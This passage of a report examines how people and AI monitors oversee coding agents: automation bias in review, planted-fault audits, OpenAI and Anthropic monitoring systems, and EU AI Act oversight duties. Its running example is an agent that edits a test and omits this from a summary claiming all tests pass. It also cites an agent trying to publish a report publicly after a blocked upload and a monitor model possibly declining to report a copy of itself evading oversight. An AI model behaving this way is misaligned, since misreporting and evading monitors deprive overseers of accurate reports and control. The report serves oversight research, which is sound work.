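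Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who has turned off the prompts has no other way to stop the agent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly paying some attention, but the figures don't show that they would have stopped a dangerous command, which may finish running before anyone can interrupt it.

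Turning off prompts can still be sensible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some engineers still check manually in the few cases that matter most. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic customer story, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes going back to checking each command by hand when working on live infrastructure.

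Users who keep approval prompts turned on may still not get enough information from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, and the prompt doesn't show them. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how often such prompts lead to harm, because users don't report the harmless cases.

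### Checking the code afterwards

An engineer might approve commands quickly, believing that a careful review of the finished code will catch anything serious. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, and 61% of them also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code would catch a bad edit but not an upload of customer records.

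The best evidence on code review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

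The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This pattern suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and dealt with the extra volume by approving more, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading, since sound code needs no comment.

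Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 target, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. That period includes waiting, so it does not measure reading time. The engineers may have been warier of AI-written code while also having less time for all code.

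Reviewers in open-source AI projects also have more code to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, in the projects it examined, human comments per thousand lines fell by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. By then, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments about that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. This rough comparison suggests that reviewers were not necessarily working less.

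*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than people's did. Both findings can be true if a minority of agents' pull requests attract long discussions.

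Much of the discussion on agents' pull requests is not human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents wrote 72% of the comments on them. Of the comments people wrote on them, 26% were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. The only person who looks at an agent's pull request may also be the one who gave the agent its task. That person's review counts as independent only if the agent is considered the author.

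*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment on how people read code they believe an AI wrote. In it, 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files, all written by people but with some passages labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages, but their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers took to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

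Khojah and colleagues also cite work by Bertram and others in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. This habit could help in the invoicing example, provided the engineer reads the edited test instead of only noting that it passes.

### Defects that get through

Some faults reach the finished program, but the evidence conflicts on whether agents' code contains more of them than people's code. Baumann and colleagues scanned code that developers had committed (saved to the project) for known kinds of security weakness. In 41% of sessions, the agent had written more than 99% of the committed lines. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code people and agents wrote together.

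Users also committed a larger share of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code (65%) than when they shared the writing (56%). They may have checked less, or the agent may have done better on the tasks they left to it.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of security weakness that was clearly more common in agents' pull requests than in people's. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. One of the two studies counted weaknesses per line, and the other counted pull requests that contained them. A second person is also more likely to see a pull request than a direct commit, which might account for some of the difference between the studies' results.

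At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise as human review decreased. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weaker evidence about subtle faults, because engineers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports less favourable 2025 data from the analytics company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily had 9% more bugs, and their pull requests were 154% larger and took 91% longer to review. Those teams also completed more work, so they did not necessarily have more bugs per change.

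Such records cannot show what share of defects reviewers miss, because the total number of defects is unknown. Dissanayake and colleagues knew the total in their experiment, and most of the defects got through review.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI to help them review code. Those who had were slightly more likely to report difficulty with the volume of reviews, but that difficulty may have led them to try AI.

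*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study that tested whether AI-written reviews help expert developers. Developers who received the reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code.

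## What makes reviewers check

AI-written reviews did not help expert developers find more of the serious problems, so an employer who wants to catch those problems has to improve the human review itself. Telling people to check more carefully is the easiest approach, but it has done little in experiments. Letting people experience the machine's failures has worked better, and so has asking for their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Both take time, and apparently no published study has tested either on engineers who approve an agent's work.

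### Telling people to check

Skitka tried several versions of this approach with the 144 students who did the joystick task alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must verify every instruction. A third group got the same order, plus a lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. In the pairs, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor and worked through 75 multiplication problems.

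Students who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who could choose whether to verify, a difference that may be due to chance. The word on the screen made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Only the lesson helped, and it reduced only commission errors. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each training group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from requiring students to verify.

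*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reported that pairs did no better than people working alone. A parallel NASA simulation with two-pilot crews also found that the errors persisted, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

The "Verify" prompt probably failed because it appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it gave students no reason to doubt one more than another. A reminder to review carefully at the top of every pull request has the same weakness.

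A second approver may help less than an employer expects because each approver can leave the checking to the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

Training can reduce automation bias, but it cannot prevent it, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes of both training and instructions. Skitka's short lesson cut commission errors by about a third. Longer courses have not clearly done better. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still scored lower when the model's recommendations were flawed, although that trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

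### Explanations and confidence values

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that a system's explanations often make it more acceptable to users without improving their decisions or reducing automation bias.

In one of those studies, Cecil and colleagues asked 1,403 people to select job candidates and found that explanations did not offset the harm from wrong advice. In another, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that highlighted the areas that led to the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

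There were exceptions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Similarly, in the experiments on trace formats, a layout helped if it made a step quicker to check. In a loan-assessment study with 40 students, Dikmen and Burns gave some of them facts about lending alongside the AI's prediction, and those students relied less on wrong predictions. The equivalent in the invoicing example would be a link to the company's rounding policy, which would help the engineer more than another paragraph from the agent.

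Romeo and Conti compared the 35 studies without pooling their results and left out conference papers. None of the studies was about reviewing software. Their conclusion still deserves some weight because the studies covered fields as different as medicine, finance and defence.

Showing reviewers the machine's confidence has worked better, though in far fewer studies. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated value for the aid's confidence in its own performance.

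The pilots with the updated value had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. If the value drops at the right moment, a pilot can tell which recommendation to doubt, which isn't possible with only an overall figure.

Such a value is hard to produce for a coding agent. It has to fall when the agent is likely to be wrong, and the agent's own statement of confidence can't replace a measurement. In the invoicing example, a value based on test results would mislead reviewers, because the edited test would raise it.

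### Making reviewers answerable

Reviewers have more reason to look for faults if they expect to be held accountable for missing them. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what 181 participants were accountable for. Accountability for accuracy reduced errors, but accountability for speed did not.

When a manager counts merged changes, engineers are accountable for speed. The software company that told its staff to double their output set this kind of target. A manager can also make engineers responsible for quality, but speed matters more in practice, because the manager sees the number of approvals every evening and may never learn that one of them let through a wrong invoice total.

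Other experiments have found less benefit. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held some of the airline pilots in their 1998 simulations accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Accountability in a simulator may add little for professionals who are already responsible for the safety of their flights. Whatever the experimenters had told them, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

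Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates using an AI dashboard. Telling them that the system could make errors made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

The evidence on accountability is mixed, and it suggests that what people have to answer for matters more than a general reminder of their responsibility. Romeo and Conti conclude from this study and an earlier review that accountability lacks empirical support. Their conclusion is too strong because they searched only for work published since 2015, which excludes the experiment with 181 participants. Accountability may also lead reviewers who fear blame to reject sound changes to protect themselves.

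### Practice with failures

The AutoCAMS researchers found that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than hearing that one might occur. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had encountered two faults that raised no alarm during training did much better when the aid first missed an alarm than students who had only been warned. During an hour of practice, they wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them what they had missed.

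The feedback was essential to the design, because a student who missed a silent fault and never found out would have thought the aid worked perfectly.

The benefit did not, however, extend to checking the aid's diagnoses. An earlier experiment, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look harder for faults when the aid reported none. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed and still trust the machine's other functions.

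An engineer who has practised only on summaries with false statements may therefore get good at checking statements but still not look for omissions. The practice set would need both kinds of fault. An hour might cover ten changes, including one whose summary falsely claims that the tests passed and another whose summary omits an edit to a test. Most of the effort goes into preparing realistic examples and keeping them up to date as agents change.

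Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis can improve people's later decisions as well as their checking. In the second AutoCAMS experiment of 2012, two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe an experiment with the same two variables, length of use and earlier failures, and report that earlier failures had stronger effects than length of use.

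At work, noticing a single failure may be as effective as training, as it nearly was for the students in Bahner's experiment who had received only the warning. But an engineer may never notice the first fault that a summary leaves out, so practice is more useful for omitted steps than for faults that become apparent on their own.

Early failures can also make people too sceptical. In another study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. An engineer who finishes training convinced that the agent is useless will waste time redoing sound work.

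### Planted errors in daily work

The effects of practice fade, and practice sessions show only how people behave when they know they are practising. Airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it.

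People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe later found that giving people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped them miss fewer when targets became rare again.

These results make planting artificial threats a sensible policy, but they do not prove that it leads screeners to catch more real weapons. Airports can count how many artificial threats a screener misses, but nobody knows how many real ones get through.

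The method transfers to code review fairly easily. Anthropic's study of permission prompts showed that a company can display a dangerous command with no risk of running it. With a pull request, the review software would have to withdraw the planted change before anyone could merge it. The employer could plant an omitted step by taking a real change that edits a test and deleting the sentence in the summary that mentions the edit.

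Suppose an engineer reviews 60 changes a day and one in 500 contains a serious fault. The engineer comes across a serious fault about once every eight working days, and may not recognise it. Planting one fault a day gives the engineer something to find every day, and also breaks up the steady run of successes that led people in the simulators to stop watching.

After ten weeks the engineer has seen 50 planted faults. If the engineer caught 40 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The catch rate is d in the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, and employers would otherwise have to guess it. Planted faults also let employers hold engineers accountable for accuracy, because someone knows the right answer to each planted case.

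The catch rate applies only to the kinds of fault that the employer has planted. Unlike a weapon in a suitcase, which has a familiar shape, an agent's fault may be one that nobody has thought to imitate. The training effects in AutoCAMS were so specific that practice on planted test edits might not help engineers notice an upload of customer records. Engineers may also relax once they have found the day's planted fault, so the number planted each day should vary. One six-minute check a day takes each engineer about 25 hours a year.

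### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Several experiments have tested asking reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This gives them something to compare the machine's answer with, whereas people who see that answer first tend to look for reasons to agree with it.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people who were choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. In one design, participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In two others, they had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty.

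When the AI was wrong, people followed it significantly less often with the designs that made them think first. When it was right, they did about equally well with either approach. But they preferred and trusted the simpler displays, and found the others more demanding. People who enjoy mental effort gained the most, and a reviewer near the end of a long queue may not feel like making that effort.

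Later tests, which Romeo and Conti also reviewed, support the basic effect but complicate it. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy but also made wrong answers more misleading. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes, and sometimes came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

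Time pressure also weakens the remedy. In a study of 40 people, Cao and colleagues varied how much time participants had before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. More time beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgement, and less time afterwards drew them towards the AI's answer. People resisted the AI more on a spatial reasoning task than on a task that involved estimating a count. If an employer adds a box for the engineer's own answer but leaves the queue at 60, the engineer may enter a hasty guess.

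Judging first, if applied in full to code, would require the engineer to write the fix before looking at the agent's version, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A more practical approach is to write down a smaller prediction before opening the change, such as which files it should touch or what a particular order should total after the fix. This takes a minute, and the engineer can then notice if an edited test contradicts the prediction.

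Engineers might resent even this. Many Claude Code users already turn off permission prompts, and they would probably also turn off a question attached to all 60 changes.

### A review procedure for the altered test

The remedies can be combined if the engineer makes fewer decisions and spends longer on each. Users reject a far larger share of Claude Code's plans than of its permission requests. This suggests that people read more closely when they get fewer requests and each concerns a question they care about.

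Suppose the review software flags any change that edits an existing test, touches payments or contacts an outside service, and that it flags ten of the day's 60 changes. The engineer reviews those ten, plus two others chosen at random and one planted change. The other 48 go through on automated checks alone. At six minutes each, the 13 reviews take 78 minutes. Reviewing the two random changes gives the team some chance of learning that serious faults are getting through unflagged.

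The invoicing change is among the ten because it edits a test. The review goes as follows:

1. The engineer sees the original request and the old test, and answers one question: what should this order total after the fix? The engineer enters 19.99, or admits to not knowing.
2. The engineer then sees the changed line, taken from the version-control record, with links to the full list of changes and the log of commands. The next question is which rule makes 20.00 correct. The answer has to name a source that the agent did not write, such as the company's rounding policy, and the engineer has to open it. A quotation supplied by the agent is not enough, because the passage might apply to another currency.
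3. The review software runs the original test against the new code, and the engineer sees it fail.
4. Only now does the engineer read the agent's summary, with its statement that all tests pass, and decide whether to approve the change.

If the company has adopted a new rounding rule, the engineer finds it in the second step and approves. If there is no such rule, the engineer rejects the new total before reading the agent's account. The sentence missing from the summary does no harm in either case, because none of the earlier steps depends on it.

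A similar review could catch the upload of customer records. The question would be why a rounding fix needed to contact that service, and it would link to the network log. This would work only if the company records network traffic independently of the agent.

Experiments have tested some parts of this procedure in other kinds of work:

| Part of the procedure | Closest evidence | What nobody appears to have tested |
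|---|---|---|
| Fewer decisions | People with competing tasks check less | Whether engineers with a shorter queue use the time to check |
| Own answer first | Several experiments, including Buçinca's and Agudo's | A one-minute prediction before code review |
| A source the agent did not write | Facts about lending reduced reliance on wrong predictions | Whether engineers open and understand the source |
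| Raw record and original test | A side view of air traffic helped people cope with bad advice | The effect on faults that a summary omits |
| Planted change with feedback | AutoCAMS training and laboratory searches | Whether engineers then catch more real faults |

The flag is the weakest part, since the engineer will see few of the faults it misses. A team could test the rest by giving the procedure to half its reviewers, leaving the others with their usual page, and counting how many planted edits each group catches per hour.

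## Human review behind AI monitors, and what the law asks of it

OpenAI and Anthropic use flags much more than the invoicing team would. A monitoring model checks nearly everything their internal coding agents do, and people look mainly at what it flags. Reviewers get fewer cases and have better reason to suspect each one, which should help them pay attention. But they also have to trust the monitor when it raises no alert.

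### How developers divide the work

OpenAI built the monitor for its internal coding agents on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor reviews the whole record of a session, including the chain of thought, the commands and their output, within 30 minutes of the session's end. By March 2026 it had run for five months and covered at least 99.9% of the agents' traffic. It had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. No real conversation had triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

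People could not have done this reading. At one minute each, reading even ten million sessions would take nearly 200 people working full time for five months. A thousand alerts over the same period is six or seven a day, which a team spending half an hour on each could review in a little over three hours a day.

The 99.9% figure applied only to coding agents. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the broader system the company then introduced. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

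If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. By October, four automated layers preceded the human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

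Anthropic checks some actions before they happen and others afterwards. Auto mode is the default for all its internal use of Claude Code, so a classifier allows or blocks commands while the agent works. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do next. An Anthropic risk report lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code sessions and monitoring of pull requests as after-the-fact checks. The company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

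The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposes automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a safeguard once models become capable of undermining human control. It is a plan and gives no figures for alerts or review times.

### Fewer cases, with more faults among them

Reading alerts suits a human reviewer better than approving changes one by one. Suppose agents run ten million sessions, 100 of which contain a serious fault, and the monitor raises 1,000 alerts, 90 of them for real faults. A reviewer who opened sessions at random would find a fault in one of every 100,000, while one who opened alerts would find a fault in about one of every 11. In the laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common, so the higher rate of faults should by itself help reviewers miss fewer.

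Many of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from staff testing the system. If the reviewers could not tell which alerts were tests, the tests may have kept them attentive, as airports keep screeners attentive by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images.

Reviewers can still defer to the monitor. OpenAI's monitor assigns each case a category and a severity, and a reviewer who sees "moderate" first may look for reasons to agree. The software could hide the rating until the reviewer has entered their own. False alarms are another problem. In the example, ten of every eleven alerts are false, and a reviewer who has dismissed ten in a row may dismiss the eleventh too quickly.

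OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts reduces that danger, because a team that reaches no conclusion has to stop the activity. The quickest response to a permission prompt, by contrast, lets the agent continue. But the rule also puts the team under time pressure, and pausing a large training run is expensive, so its members have a motive to decide the alarm is false.

The motive to let an agent continue is stronger when its user makes the decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. That user wants the job finished, and so has more to gain from letting the model continue than a member of the safety staff would.

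### The sessions that nobody opens

In the example, ten of the 100 faulty sessions trigger no alert, so people reading the 1,000 alerts can find at most 90 faults, however carefully they read. If they recognise 80% of the faults they see, they find 72. More time or better training might help them find 85, but they would still miss the ten that triggered no alert, because nobody opens the 9,999,000 sessions without alerts.

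OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case employees had reported separately. This is only mildly reassuring, because faults that are hard for the monitor to detect may also be hard for employees to notice. The company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Staff who treat the absence of flags as evidence of safety risk making the same mistake as the film readers who were reassured by unmarked mammograms.

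A monitor may also raise no alerts because somebody has switched it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. Roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. To a reviewer, this would have looked the same as a period when nobody asked for anything dangerous.

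Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Having people also read a random sample of unflagged sessions does little to catch very rare faults. If they read 1,000 of the unflagged sessions in the example, they have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing at least one of the ten missed faults. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 2.6 million.

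Random samples are much better at revealing a monitor that has failed badly. Suppose a wrong setting has switched the monitor off for one team, and 1% of that team's sessions contain a fault. A random sample of 300 of the team's sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault. The sample has to cover every team and every kind of access, or it may miss the group for which the monitor is off.

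People can also review the sessions where a missed fault would do the most harm. If 10,000 of the unflagged sessions involve passwords or the monitor's own code, and those 10,000 contain five of the ten missed faults, reading 1,000 of them gives a 41% chance of finding at least one fault.

Planting faults is a quicker way to measure the monitor. If staff add 200 known faults to ordinary traffic and the monitor flags 180, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did something similar for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the auto mode classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of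 those it had previously caught.

OpenAI tested its monitor for long-running sessions by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. However, replays and synthetic attacks test only for problems that people have already found or imagined, so people still have to read some unflagged sessions to find others.

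### Replacing the approver and auditing the monitor

Anthropic argues that automated review works better than what tired people do in practice. In the planted-command study, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. Many users had turned off permission prompts, so without a classifier they often had no check at all. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. From mid-May 2026, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

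People still make some decisions under this approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then gets a request when something unusual is happening, and has not already clicked through many routine ones.

A model that checks a similar model may share its weaknesses, which is the argument against relying on the classifier alone. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. A developer that uses its best model as both agent and monitor has little reason to assume that their misses are unrelated. A model that was trying to escape oversight might not report a copy of itself. Even without such a motive, both copies might accept the same bad excuse for editing a test.

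Some people inside the companies share this concern. In September 2026 an OpenAI scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. The scientist wanted shared safety requirements backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations.

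Developers can reduce the overlap by combining different kinds of monitor. A detector that inspects a model's internal activity may pick up something the chain of thought omits. A model from another company may miss different problems.

Human approvers may not provide a check that is independent of the monitor. In the planted-command study, the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. This weakens the case for asking a person to approve every command. An auditor, however, can spend an hour on one session and consult evidence the monitor never had, such as a network log.

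The two positions are therefore compatible. The evidence favours letting a model handle routine approvals, provided that people spend some of the time saved on audits, using planted faults and sessions the monitor did not flag. An employer who drops human approvals without starting these audits may not find out when the monitor fails.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no others, and they found no explanation in the drafting history for why it names only this one.

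A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. A coding agent that fixes invoicing software normally would not be high-risk, but a system that selects job applicants would be, even if a coding agent had written it.

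The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 therefore has little direct effect on how OpenAI or Anthropic supervise their own coding agents. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a California law requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models that exceed legal thresholds for computing power.

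Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a gap in the high-risk category. A provider can decide that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system that is only meant to support a decision can end up determining it if the person relies too heavily on the system. No authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale, and the duty to address automation bias does not apply to systems outside the high-risk category.

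### Who has to counter the bias, and how to prove it

The Act gives the explicit duty to the provider, but many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases each person handles, what training they get and what other work they have. In the invoicing example, the engineer's employer sets the queue at 60, and the agent's maker cannot shorten it.

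Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading it together with Article 14. Deployers would then also have to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. They consider this reading plausible, but the text leaves open whether it is correct.

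Laux and Ruschemeier reject the idea that a provider can comply with Article 14 just by displaying a warning. The article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know whether its warning is effective without assessing the result. Skitka's experiment with the word "Verify" also gives little reason to think that a warning would work.

They also point out the opposite risk, that a provider could protect itself by designing a system that encourages people to overrule it too often. The deployer would then bear the consequences of the mistakes, and some applicants might lose a loan or a job interview because a person had wrongly overruled the system.

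Violations can lead to substantial fines but would be hard for a regulator to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval seldom establishes bias, since attentive people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told about the bias and check the recorded times of their decisions for signs of inattention. Like the AutoCAMS logs, such records can show that a check was skipped but cannot prove that somebody understood the case.

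People may also disagree about what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider states that its hiring system will select minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that of the most successful group. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this may have trusted the system too much, or may have judged the selection fair for other reasons. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics.

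Planted errors would help with both problems, because the right answers are known and reviewers can be judged on their catch rate instead of a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest something similar. They want the Act's harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show compliance, to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They think the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

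Software companies could run such tests fairly cheaply with planted errors.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green raised a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

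Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

The experiments on automation bias support much of the first claim. They provide no evidence on the second, which is about how institutions behave.

Courts don't have to accept a reviewer who is in charge only on paper, which partly answers Green. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how lenders actually decided. It held that a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, even though a person at the lender had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and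 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions in this sense.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that people are needed to hear appeals and answer for outcomes, as well as to catch errors. Those are good reasons to keep people responsible for a system, but they do not require a person to approve each decision.

The testers in Anthropic's study refused about one dangerous command in seven. That is better than no check if the company would have used the agent anyway, but if it released the agent only because it could promise human approval, the promise increased the risk. Green is concerned with the second situation, and the concern applies equally to an AI developer that reassures a regulator by saying that its staff review every serious alert.

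### What a claim about human review should report

Other safety-critical industries require safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. If a developer's safety argument depends on human reviewers, it should include evidence of how well the reviewers perform.

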